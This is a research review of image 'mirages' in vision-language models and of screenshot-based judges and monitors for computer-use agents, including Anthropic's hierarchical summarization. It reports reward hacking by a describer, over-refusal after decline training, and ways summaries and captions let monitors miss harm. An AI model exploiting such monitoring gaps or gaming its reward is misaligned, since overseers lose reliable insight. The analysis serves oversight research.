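Models that describe missing images can still use the images they do receive. Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and some of their data support this. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image, which left 428 of 1,730. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%, so the images must have helped a great deal. On MicroVQA questions filtered the same way, the two models scored only 15.4% and 23.2%, about what guessing among five options would give. A model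 may therefore use one kind of image well and get little from another, so a good score on photographs is weak evidence of how well it reads screenshots.

### Results for newer models

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. They paired each question in turn with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and one from another field. They also tried a prompt that made the model classify the image as related, unrelated or blank when it answered. The published rates are shares of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid. The table converts these rates to shares of the invalid inputs.

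| Model | Answered without expressing doubt, ordinary prompt | Classified as related, classification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.1% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 99.6% | 79.5% |

The strong models can evidently recognise most unsuitable images but seldom say so unless asked. The first column is probably too high, because the judge checked the ordinary answers only for uncertainty, so a model that correctly described the wrong image would count as producing a mirage. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) compared a similar judge with one that also had a caption of the image actually shown. Across ten smaller open models, mirage rates were 70% to 98% without the caption and 45% to 88% with it.

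Anthropic's models seem to be getting better at noticing missing inputs, which include more than images. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the company's tests, Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing missing context 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that this later model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than previous ones. These results cannot be compared with those in the table, where two-thirds of the invalid inputs were real pictures of the wrong thing.

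### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to two features of ordinary training. The first is that a model may lose little by ignoring the image. If *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question, the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss (the error that training minimises) than the best model that uses it, by exactly

I(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

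where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose that 95% of expense forms have a receipt and the screenshot always settles the matter. Ignoring the screenshot then costs 0.29 bits per answer, compared with a full bit if only half the forms had one. The more predictable the scenes, the weaker the pressure to look.

The second is that the training examples always come with a suitable image, so nothing in training determines how the model responds without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it responds as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. That would explain the bias towards disease, since medical images tend to enter collections because they show something noteworthy. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it directly.

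The proposed remedy, TIDE, adds the missing cases to training. The first stage trains the connector between the visual encoder and the language model to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. The second stage presents each question with its right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field, and the model should decline to answer in the last three cases. The results below are averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

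| Input and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, other field: mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field: mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: model declines | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across all ten models, the overall mirage rate on invalid images fell to between 2.9% and 18.1%. This reduction came with unnecessary refusals, and their frequency varied a lot between runs. In the run with the lowest mirage rate, InternVL3-8B refused to describe about 44.3% of valid images, which would make it useless for describing scenes. The absolute mirage rates are probably too high, since human labels confirmed only about 60% of the mirages the judge reported.

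Anyone who trains a describer on their own screenshots could make mirages more common without noticing. In one control experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone. Its accuracy on such images rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. Ordinary testing would have shown only the gain in accuracy. Adding black images to the training eliminated mirages on black images, but the model still produced them for 91.6% of wrong images. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images also helped little, leaving the rate at 77.3%.

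### Looking for mirages inside the model

A model might also disregard an image it did receive, which is harder to detect because the answer looks the same. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the response without it gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model objected to the missing image. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the activations. To keep the wording of questions from revealing the label, they used paraphrases of the same question about the same image that had led to different labels.

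On test sets where guessing would score 50%, a probe that used activations only from the run with the image was right 72.2% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that saw only the text of the responses scored 64.9% and 52.2%. The activations seem to contain some information beyond the text, but too little for a reliable alarm. Probes that used the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 91.8% and 77.4%. Part of that accuracy may come from how the labels were defined, because they depend on how similar the two responses are.

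Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone, and in the other it forms an internal representation of a false image. They present this as a hypothesis, based mainly on how the probes' accuracy differed between benchmarks. The labels are also uncertain, because a model that examined the image carefully may give the same answer it would have given without it.

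### Withholding the image as a control

A pipeline can catch some missing images without using a VLM. It can block any request that lacks a readable image and use simple pixel statistics to detect blank ones. Miah and colleagues found that such statistics detected almost all black images. Running them along with a check of whether the image suited the question added about 6% to the processing time.

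These checks don't show how the describer responds to a bad input they miss. Asadi and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with and without the image. An operator could do this by resending a random share of requests with the image withheld or replaced by a black one. The text has to stay identical, including any line that counts attachments, because a model behaves differently when the text indicates that the image is missing.

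Suppose 150 of 200 requests sent without an image produce a normal-looking report. If the pipeline loses ten images a day, seven or eight false reports a day will reach the reader. The control measures only how often the describer writes a report without an image, so the operator still has to count the lost images separately.

Comparing the paired answers can also show whether the image affects the description, but one matching pair proves little. If an expense form has a receipt, a model that reads the screen and a model that assumes a typical form will both report the receipt. Unusual scenes are more informative, so an operator could use forms known to lack a receipt and check that the description changes when the model receives the image.

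Asadi and colleagues report that a system built on such comparisons reduced the mirage rate of a group of heart-imaging models to zero without losing accuracy. Asking the same model the same question repeatedly is a weak substitute. Miah and colleagues used the variation among 11 answers to rank inputs, and this placed a valid input above an invalid one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

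Wrong images of the right kind are the hardest case for both the trained models and automatic checks. On one set of chest X-rays, Miah and colleagues' measure of whether an image suited the question did no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another patient's. The equivalent for a computer agent is a stale screenshot, which shows the right program as it looked a minute earlier. Checking the timestamp is a better defence against stale screenshots than checking the contents of the picture.

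Damaged images also need their own tests, because a model that reliably reports a black frame may still confidently describe a noisy one. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) gradually degraded eye photographs that the medical model MedGemma had initially interpreted correctly. At the study's breaking point for each kind of damage, the model still answered for 64.8% of the images with added noise but only 16.0% of the blurred ones.

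## Screenshots captioned for an AI evaluator

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early system that used screenshot captions to judge whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites and phones. In one version, a VLM describes the last screenshot of the run. A text-only language model then reads the description, the user's instruction and the list of the agent's actions, and outputs a line of reasoning and the word "success" or "failure". In another version, GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading VLM at the time, receives the screenshot directly.

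Splitting the work in two let the researchers use open models for both halves and run them cheaply on their own machines. It also let a person read the caption to see what the verdict was based on.

A text-only evaluator may also be unable to tell what an agent clicked. An action such as typing "Hello" is readable as text, but some agents record a click only as a pair of pixel coordinates, which Pan and colleagues note are meaningless without the image. On the expense form, a click at a given point could have hit Submit or Cancel. The evaluator also gets a caption of only the last screen, because early trials showed no benefit from adding earlier ones.

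### Three choices in the captioner

Pan and colleagues started from an open VLM, Qwen-VL-chat, which struggled to describe screenshots in detail. They therefore collected screenshots from websites, Android phones and iPhones, and had GPT-4V draft a description of each, with instructions not to miss anything. They manually fixed or discarded descriptions with apparent errors, then trained Qwen-VL-chat on the remaining 1,263 screenshots and their descriptions. Manual correction probably works better for wrong details than for missing ones, which are harder to notice.

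They also ran EasyOCR, a program that reads text in images, and added its output to the captioner's prompt to reduce hallucination. This should help with misread amounts and names. It helps less with icons or greyed-out buttons, and the captioner still has to match each number to its label.

The third choice was to hide the user's instruction from the captioner. When the captioner was given the instruction, it more often described page features that were relevant to the task but not on the screen. This is probably because an instruction to attach a receipt makes the captioner more likely to write "receipt attached", even when the field is empty. Pan and colleagues call hiding the instruction critical, but they don't report error rates with and without the instruction, and their captioner was a small model that is now long out of date.

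### How often the judges were right

Pan and colleagues tested the judges on two sets of runs. The first came from WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of websites. Each task has a handwritten test of success, which they call the oracle. In the second set, three agents and human demonstrators attempted 120 Android tasks, and people judged the results.

| Judge | Agreement on WebArena | Agreement on Android |
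|---|---|---|
| Captioner + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4V, looking directly | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner + Mixtral (an open language model) | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, looking directly | 68.0% | 70.2% |

The caption-based judges did about as well as GPT-4V. On WebArena, the gap between GPT-4V and the better caption-based judge was about 12 runs out of 812. With the same captioner, replacing Mixtral with GPT-4 as the model reading the captions raised agreement by almost eight points on WebArena and lowered it by three on Android. Pan and colleagues take Qwen-VL-chat's poor results as support for splitting the work between a captioner and a language model. But the caption-based judges also had the extra training, the machine-read text and a different language model, so the split alone may explain little of the gain.

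The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look because the agent being judged succeeded on only about 14% of tasks. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the oracle about 86% of the time, more than any judge in the table. The oracle also makes mistakes. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label runs from five sets of web tasks, including WebArena, and found that the official tests passed only 55.9% of the runs the experts judged successful. Some of the judges' apparent errors were therefore probably correct verdicts.

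Lù and colleagues also rebuilt both kinds of judge with GPT-4o, a stronger model, in every role. Of the runs that the caption-based judge passed, 67.7% had succeeded, compared with 67.6% for the judge that saw the screenshot, so about a third of each judge's passes were wrong. The caption-based judge did worse on VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on what things look like (56.0% against 61.2%), but better on a set of complex office tasks (66.7% against 59.3%).

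A simpler judge that looked at the last screenshot without a captioner was correct on 68.1% of the runs it passed. It recognised 80.3% of the successful runs, while the caption-based judge recognised 71.9%. The two judges had different prompts, so captions may not explain the difference, but the result gives little reason to add a captioner when the judge can see the screen.

Which errors matter most depends on the judge's purpose. Pan and colleagues used their judge to tell an agent when to try again, and their preliminary study suggested that rejecting a success did more harm than accepting a failure. An agent that repeats a finished task nearly always spoils it. For a clerk paying expense claims, accepting a failure is usually worse, so a judge tuned for retries could be a poor choice for oversight.

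### Errors that came from the captions

To find out why the judges erred, Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by each judge on WebArena. They attributed about 10% of the caption-based judges' errors to important information lost in the caption. Misreading the screenshot caused about 5% of GPT-4V's errors. Faulty reasoning caused about 50% of the errors for the judges that used GPT-4 or GPT-4V and 70% for the one that used Mixtral. Most of the remaining errors came from unclear tasks or success criteria.

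If the 10% figure is right, captions caused the judge that used GPT-4 to give a wrong verdict in about two of every 100 runs. The estimate is rough, since 10% of 30 verdicts is only three. It is also a poor guide to how often the captions were wrong, because when most runs fail, a judge can reject a run for other reasons and never need the missing detail. Pan and colleagues found wrong reasoning in about 10% of the correct verdicts they checked.

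In one example, a map page showed travel times for driving and for public transport. The caption gave the public transport time in place of the driving time. This looked like an ordinary answer to the user's question to the text-only judge, but GPT-4V, which could see the page, judged the example correctly.

Direct access to the screen did not always help. In another run, an agent tried to fork a software project (make its own copy), and the site displayed an error message. All the judges, including GPT-4V, missed the message and passed the run.

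### What a describer omits when it doesn't know the question

A describer that is given the question may invent the expected answer, for example by reporting a receipt that isn't on the expense form. Asking for a general description instead makes this less likely, but the describer may then leave out what the evaluator needs, such as the duplicate notice.

*Read Before You Use* measured the second risk. It took 245 questions answerable from a dataset's reference captions, then replaced those captions with ones written by models that had not seen the questions. Qwen3-VL-4B's captions contained enough information to answer 67.3% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini's contained enough for 60.8%. A small VLM answered 53.9% of the questions correctly from the images, 75.6% from the reference captions and under 49% from either model's captions. Good captions can therefore be more useful to a weak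 model than the images, but the captions these two models wrote were less useful.

One question concerned a small loading spinner beside the mouse cursor. GPT-4o-mini left it out. Qwen3-VL-4B called it a gear icon and suggested that the desktop was in "a clean and idle state". Either caption would have misled a judge asked whether a program had finished loading, but the second error is worse because it implies that loading had finished.

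Giving the judge both the image and the caption may not solve the problem. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) asked four small VLMs about objects that covered less than 5% of a photograph, then added each model's own general caption beside the image. Between 14.4% and 20.9% of previously correct answers became wrong. Accuracy rose when the caption mentioned the object and fell when it didn't, and neutral text of the same length did much less damage. The caption drew the models' attention away from the part of the image they needed. Artificially restoring attention to the image recovered much of the lost accuracy.

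### GUI-HalluBench: naming an element that isn't there

The opposite risk is harder to measure on screenshots. The closest evidence comes from GUI-HalluBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests whether models can locate a named element on a screen. Zhang, Jing and colleagues built it from 2,000 English and Chinese screens of phones, websites and desktop programs for their paper *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*. In about 40% of cases, the element is present but has a look-alike, such as a "Tennis" icon near a "Table Tennis" one. In the other 60%, the element is absent but would be plausible on that screen, such as a "Security Lock" button in a phone's control centre. The absent-element cases resemble POPE's hardest questions, which asked about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture.

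The table shows error rates on the English screens, calculated from the published success rates.

| Model | Wrong location for an element with a look-alike | Failure to report that an element is absent |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 34.0% | 37.5% |
| JEDI-7B | 36.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.8% | 32.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.5% | 36.0% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 49.2% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 (Project Mariner) | 49.3% | 28.4% |
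| Claude Computer Use | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 30.6% |

Even the best model failed to report more than a quarter of the absent elements. JEDI and UI-TARS, two models trained specifically to operate screens, did much worse, possibly because training examples for such models nearly always contain the element to click. JEDI was among the best at finding elements that existed, so a model that locates elements well may still not notice when they are missing.

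These error rates come from a task that asks for coordinates, not descriptions. The prompt names an element and demands "only" its coordinates, so a model has to disobey the format to report that the element is absent. A request to describe the attached receipt also pressures a model to answer as if the item were there, but a general request to describe the screen does not. The first column also includes imprecise coordinates as errors, so it probably overstates how often models confuse similar icons. The commercial models date from 2024, and the newest open ones are small models from 2025. The leading models of late 2026 may do much better.

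Asking a model to list everything on the screen before locating the element helped a little. For Qwen3-VL-8B on English screens, errors with look-alikes fell by 3.1 percentage points and failures to report that an element was absent fell by 0.7. Further training that included 10,000 examples of both kinds helped more, cutting failures on absent elements from 32.2% to 25.7%.

Some judges use the opposite order. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reprints the prompt of a judge called ZeroGUI, which first describes what the screenshots should look like if the agent succeeded and then what it sees in them. This could focus the judge on the right details, but it also means the judge has a description of success in its context before it describes the real screen. If Pan and colleagues' observation holds for newer models, this order makes the judge more likely to report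 success when the agent failed.

### Giving the describer part of the question

A describer can know what kind of question to expect without knowing the question itself. *CapWAP* (2020) trained captioning models to help answer the questions that a particular group of users tends to ask, then tested them on unseen questions. On a set based on questions from blind people, the captions led to correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than those of the best general-purpose model. *CapWAP* also notes that rewarding captions for the answers they support does not penalise false statements.

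Giving a model a list of topics to cover can make its captions less useful. When Yang and colleagues listed aspects to describe, such as objects and their colours, the captions were less useful in 23 of 25 categories than those from a request for a long description. Many models filled in the list like a form, with brief, empty phrases. GPT-5 scored 90.8% on documents with the plain request "Describe this image in detail" and 72.4% with the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score barely changed, so an operator would need to test such a list on the model that will use it.

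*Prism* (2024) lets the text-only reader decide what the describer should look at. The reader sees the question but not the image, and writes an instruction that the system adds to a general request for a description. For the expense form, the reader could ask for the contents of every field and the text of any notice. That would direct the describer to the receipt field without suggesting that it contains a receipt. The wording matters, because "describe the attached receipt" would bring back the original problem.

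Training can change whether general or question-specific captions work better. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a VLM describe the images in maths and science problems for a text-only reader. At first, the reader answered more problems correctly with general captions than with captions written for the question. The researchers then trained the VLM with a reward whenever the reader answered correctly. After that, captions written for the question worked better, at least when the reader also received the VLM's own draft solution.

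During training, however, the VLM learned to earn the reward by solving the problem instead of describing the image. Gou and colleagues then reduced the reward when a correct answer came from text with no caption. The same shortcut would be a serious problem in a system that judges agents. A describer rewarded for correct verdicts could learn to write "the claim is complete", and the reader would repeat that judgement with no evidence to check it against.

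## Step-by-step accounts of what a computer agent did

A caption of one screenshot describes a state, such as an expense form with an empty receipt field. It doesn't show whether the agent deleted a receipt that was there a minute earlier. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, present Behavior Judge, which describes changes instead. A VLM compares the screen before and after each action and writes down what changed. A second model then judges the run from that account.

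Researchers at Simular Research built the system to pick the best of several attempts, not to catch misbehaviour. The same agent can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so they had it try each task up to ten times from the same starting state. Repeated attempts only help if a judge can tell which one worked.

### How Behavior Judge writes an account

For each action, the describer receives the screenshot from before it, the action as a line of code, and the screenshot from after it. The account of a run with *n* actions is

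(*s*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *s*ₙ),

where *s*₀ and *s*ₙ are the real first and last screenshots and each *c* is a short text about what one action changed. The judge receives the user's request and the accounts of all the runs together, and picks one run.

Most of the safeguards deal with clicks and drags, where a few pixels matter. If a click just misses the Save button, nothing happens, but the agent may carry on as if it had saved the file. The system therefore marks the "before" screenshot exactly where the pointer acts. It also crops a square around the pointer from the "after" screenshot, enlarges it and gives it to the describer along with the full screenshot. It takes the "after" screenshot three seconds after the action because a web page may need time to load, but if a page needs five seconds, the click will still appear to have done nothing.

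The two real screenshots let the judge check the text against the start and the end of the run, but not against what happened in between.

The instructions for Behavior Judge's describer include the sentence "Never assume that the action was successful without clear evidence in the screenshots." The warning makes sense because the describer could infer from the line of code what should happen, much as the captioner built by Pan and colleagues could from the user's instruction. The published instructions for the describer don't include the user's request, so it can't form expectations from that.

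### Accounts of changes compared with other evidence

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested four kinds of evidence on OSWorld, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks in which a script checks each result. An agent using GPT-5 Mini attempted 361 tasks ten times each.

| What the judge received about each run | Success rate of the chosen runs |
|---|---|
| No judge (average of all runs) | 49.8% |
| A summary of three to six sentences | 55.0% |
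| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
| A separate caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| An account of the changes | 60.2% |

All four kinds of evidence did better than random choice, and accounts of changes did best. They led separate captions by about 12 tasks out of 361, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that screenshots alone are hard to understand and that a describer needs to report changes rather than single states. The table supports a weaker conclusion. To fit ten runs into the judge's input, they gave it only five evenly spaced screenshots per run, which could easily miss the decisive one, so the result is weak evidence about a judge that can see every screen. Also, the describer that wrote the accounts, unlike the one that wrote the captions, knew the action and had the marker and the enlarged crop, any of which may have produced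 the gain.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system, gives clearer evidence that records of changes help. One model writes a few lines about what changed at each step, and another names the button or field that each click hit. A third model reads this timeline and judges the run. If the text isn't enough, the third model can, for up to eight rounds, choose a screenshot and send a question about it to a fourth model, which sees only the question and that image.

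Wan and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the results on 278 difficult runs with human labels. They scored the judge with F1, which combines precision *P* (here the share of passed runs that had succeeded) and recall *R* (the share of successful runs that it passed):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The hypothetical judge from the first section, which passed 30 of 40 successful runs and 6 failed ones, has a precision of 83%, a recall of 75% and an F1 of 79%. The last column below gives the F1 for finding faulty steps within a run.

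| Text in the timeline | Can the judge consult screenshots? | F1 on whole runs | F1 on faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each action hit | No | 67.1 | 34.3 |
| What changed | No | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| Both | No | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Both | Yes | 74.9 | 45.7 |

Listing the changes along with the actions raised F1 on whole runs by 5.5 points. Once the judge had the changes, adding what each click hit made almost no difference. Screenshots helped most with finding faulty steps, probably because this depends on details that a few lines of text leave out.

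Even with that access, the judge was too lenient for oversight. Its precision was 64.0%, so more than a third of the runs it passed had failed. An independent human expert reached 80.3% on the same runs, which Wan and colleagues had chosen because their outcomes were hard to determine.

Showing a judge every screenshot at once can make its verdicts less accurate. In another experiment, Wan and colleagues used 123 runs that could each be judged from a single screenshot, and always included that screenshot. As they added other screenshots from the same run, the F1 of a judge based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68 to 61. Its precision fell from 56% to 45% while its recall rose slightly, so the extra screenshots made it accept more failed runs. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, which suggests that the problem was the competing content rather than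 the length of the input. Larger models may be less affected, but for a small judge like this one, a short text account of a run could be more useful than all of its screenshots.

### Comparing runs and judging a single run

Behavior Judge's results come from comparing runs, but an overseer usually has only one run and needs to know whether it went well. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also adapted an existing judge, WebJudge, to score each of the ten runs separately from 1 to 5, and then picked the run with the highest score. The chosen runs succeeded 50.4% of the time, barely better than a random choice. WebJudge differs from Behavior Judge in other ways too, but the result is a reason not to expect accounts of changes to help as much when there is only one run to judge.

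A stronger judge mattered more than a stronger describer. In another test, an agent using the open model Qwen3-VL-30B succeeded on 33.3% of tasks on average. The researchers then tried Qwen and GPT-5 as both describer and judge.

| Describer | Judge | Success rate of the chosen runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-VL-30B | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | GPT-5 | 49.4% |
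| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 51.5% |

Replacing only the judge gained 8.5 points, compared with 3.8 for replacing only the describer. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that faulty reasoning caused far more wrong verdicts than faulty captions did. A strong judge may also make up for a weak account by looking closely at the last screenshot.

Asking the judge to cite the described changes in its reasoning added about one point. Citations help a person see which statement a verdict depends on, but a judge can just as easily cite a false statement.

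### A lost minus sign

To find out why Behavior Judge made mistakes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues looked at ten runs per task by an agent using GPT-5. The judge's choice of run mattered on 159 tasks, where some runs succeeded and others failed. The judge chose a run that satisfied OSWorld's script on 78.4% of these tasks. The published averages imply that a random choice would have done so on about 62%.

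The researchers then inspected the 35 choices that the script had rejected and found that 23 were acceptable. The script had rejected them because it recognises only one predefined solution. Counting them as correct left 12 wrong choices and raised the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. The true number of wrong choices may be higher, because the researchers did not review the choices that the script had accepted. Scripts can also pass failed runs. On the web tasks in *AgentRewardBench*, human experts judged that about 16% of the runs that passed the official tests had failed.

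Eight of the 12 wrong choices came from errors in the accounts. The researchers call all eight hallucinations, but their example is a misreading. A user had asked for help making a photo's colours more vibrant. In one run the vibrancy value on the screen was −17.0, but the describer wrote that the agent had changed it to 17.0, which made a change in the wrong direction look like a success.

The enlarged crop is meant to show small details like this, but the researchers found that zooming had little effect on such errors. A crop helps when text is too small to read, but it helps less when the model overlooks a character that is already large enough to read. The judge also had the real last screenshot and still made the wrong choice.

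The analysis counts a false statement only if it led the judge to choose a bad run, so the eight errors in 159 tasks (5%) don't give the error rate of the accounts. For each task, the judge chose a run based on ten accounts, each covering many steps. If six of the ten runs succeeded, the judge could be wrong about several of them and still pick a good one. Someone who relied on a single account would not have this protection.

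A describer that sees two screens at a time may also leave out a detail that becomes important later. If the agent opens last year's expense form by mistake, the describer may write only "The agent opened an expense form." That is true, and the year may seem too minor to mention until the finance system rejects the claim. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, had annotators review 300 failed runs and mark the step at which the original mistake became identifiable. Some mistakes became identifiable only several steps after the agent made them. By then, a judge that has only text depends on the describer having recorded the relevant detail.

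### Runs that leave little to describe

The other four wrong choices had a different cause. The agent in these tests can also hand work to a coding agent, which edits files with short programs in the background. An application that already has the file open may not show the edits until someone closes and reopens the file, so one step can complete the whole task while the screen barely changes.

In one case, the user asked the agent to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". In both runs, the coding agent made the change. In the first run, the main agent failed to check the result properly, concluded that the code hadn't worked and tried to redo the task by hand. In the second, it confirmed the change and stopped. The judge chose the first run, whose account contained a series of sensible-looking steps.

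The researchers report the same pattern in the other cases. When an agent overwrote the coding agent's correct work by hand, the account of that run described the visible actions in detail, and the judge preferred it to the short account of a run that had succeeded. Every sentence in both accounts could have been true, but the shorter one did not convey the most important change because that change had hardly appeared on the screen.

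A general bias towards long texts may have contributed, but not all judges have it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one had been padded. Three favoured the longer answer, Claude leaned towards the shorter one and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was actually more complete. A detailed account of a run looks more complete, so even a judge that ignores padding could make this mistake.

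Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the problem matters more for oversight than for choosing among attempts. An agent that changes a payment by running a command may leave the screen unchanged, and an accurate account of the screen would then omit the payment. A record of the commands and the files they changed would include the missing change. The coding agent's own report is a weaker substitute, because judges are easily swayed by what an agent writes about its work.

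### Summaries of summaries at Anthropic

Behavior Judge describes one run at a time. A company that offers a computer-using model to the public has to watch far more activity, and some misuse is visible only across many runs. Clicking a button on a website could be ordinary software testing, but hundreds of clicks could be the work of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake traffic.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate computers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitored it. In the first stage, a language model summarizes a single interaction, meaning all the model's inputs and outputs, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and covers what the user wanted, any effects in the real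 world, and details such as the languages used.

In the second stage, a model receives hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, in a single request. It writes a report on the different kinds of use and the harm they might do, citing representative interactions, and assigns a level of harm that helps decide which reports people review. The instructions include a list of known harms and a request to flag other overtly harmful behaviour. As a result, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

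The method supplements classifiers that check single interactions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists it among the company's ongoing safeguards for computer use and against potentially harmful hacking.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team tested the first stage by comparing summaries with the original interactions, which included real use and deliberate attempts at misuse by testers. They judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and whether it was complete, answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% were at least mostly accurate and 98% were at least mostly complete.

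These are good results for a 2024 model, although "Mostly" allows minor errors. If the same rates held for a user with 300 interactions, the second-stage model would receive about 12 summaries with serious inaccuracies and about six with serious omissions. This hardly matters for detecting a click farm, because the pattern would still be obvious from the other summaries. But a single harmful act may occur in only one interaction, and if the summary of that interaction omits it, the other summaries won't reveal it.

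A summary can be complete on its own and still lack details that the second stage needs. Suppose an employee at the firm in the expense-form example uses an agent to file 60 claims, each between €485 and €499, just below the limit for a manager's signature. "The agent filed an expense claim for a hotel stay" is a reasonable summary of any one of them, and a rater who saw only that interaction might well call it complete. But the summaries leave out the amounts, so nobody can tell from them that the employee is avoiding the signature rule.

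Whatever the first stage drops is gone for every later stage that reads only its summaries. Write *D* for the detail, *S* for the set of first-stage summaries and *U* for the report on the user. Since the model writes *U* from *S* alone,

I(*D*; *U*) ≤ I(*D*; *S*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Using a better model for the second stage can bring the two sides closer together, but it can't raise the limit on the right.

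Human review partly avoids this limit because reviewers can open the original interactions. At launch, a reviewer first read the report on a user and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. This is a sensible way to rule out false alarms, but it does little to catch harm that the summaries left out, because reviewers have no reason to open the interactions behind a harmless-looking report. Sumers and colleagues found the reports to be highly reliable indicators of how people used the model, but reviewers who open only the suspicious cases can't tell how much misuse the other reports missed.

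Later stages can also add errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented details. They summarised court documents and books with Llama 3.1 models and gave the later stages passages from the original text, either alongside the earlier summaries or in their place. This generally made the final summaries more faithful to the source. The experiments used only text, so they are only indirect evidence that giving later stages the original screenshots would help.

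Passages from the source help less with omissions than with invented details. In Ou and Lapata's method, each stage selects its passages from those the previous stage kept, so later stages cannot recover a passage that the first stage leaves out. SeekJudge avoids this by letting its judge request any screenshot from the run at any time, but the judge can recover a missing detail only if something in the timeline prompts it to look.

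## Judges that believe the agent's account over the screen

Along with the screenshots, a judge often receives the agent's reasoning at each step, its actions and its closing statement that the task is done. Suppose the agent filling in the expense form ends with "I attached the receipt and submitted the claim", but the last screenshot shows an empty receipt field. The judge can reject the run if it reads the field correctly and gives the screenshot more weight than the agent's statement.

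### How often judges pass failed runs

In 2025, Lù and colleagues used AgentRewardBench to show that about a third of the runs passed by some judges had failed, but that benchmark covers only web tasks. *OSReward*, from July 2026, tests 27 VLMs as judges on 1,019 runs across websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models carried out the tasks in up to 100 steps. They succeeded in 440 runs and failed in 579 (57%).

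Three annotators independently reviewed every screenshot, thought and action in each run and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of an initial 1,128 runs. Two senior reviewers examined the other 282 together and settled each label by discussion. The researchers discarded 109 runs with quality problems. These counts imply that even a careful annotator working alone would have matched the final label on at most about 94% of the remaining runs.

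Each VLM received the task, the agent's reasoning and actions for the whole run, and the last five screenshots. The study scores its verdicts with two measures:

- **Success recall** is the share of successful runs that the judge passes. A low value means the judge is too strict.
- **Fail recall** is the share of failed runs that it rejects. A low value means it is too lenient. The false-success rate is 100% minus this figure.

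| Judge | All runs: accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall | Hardest 284: accuracy | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
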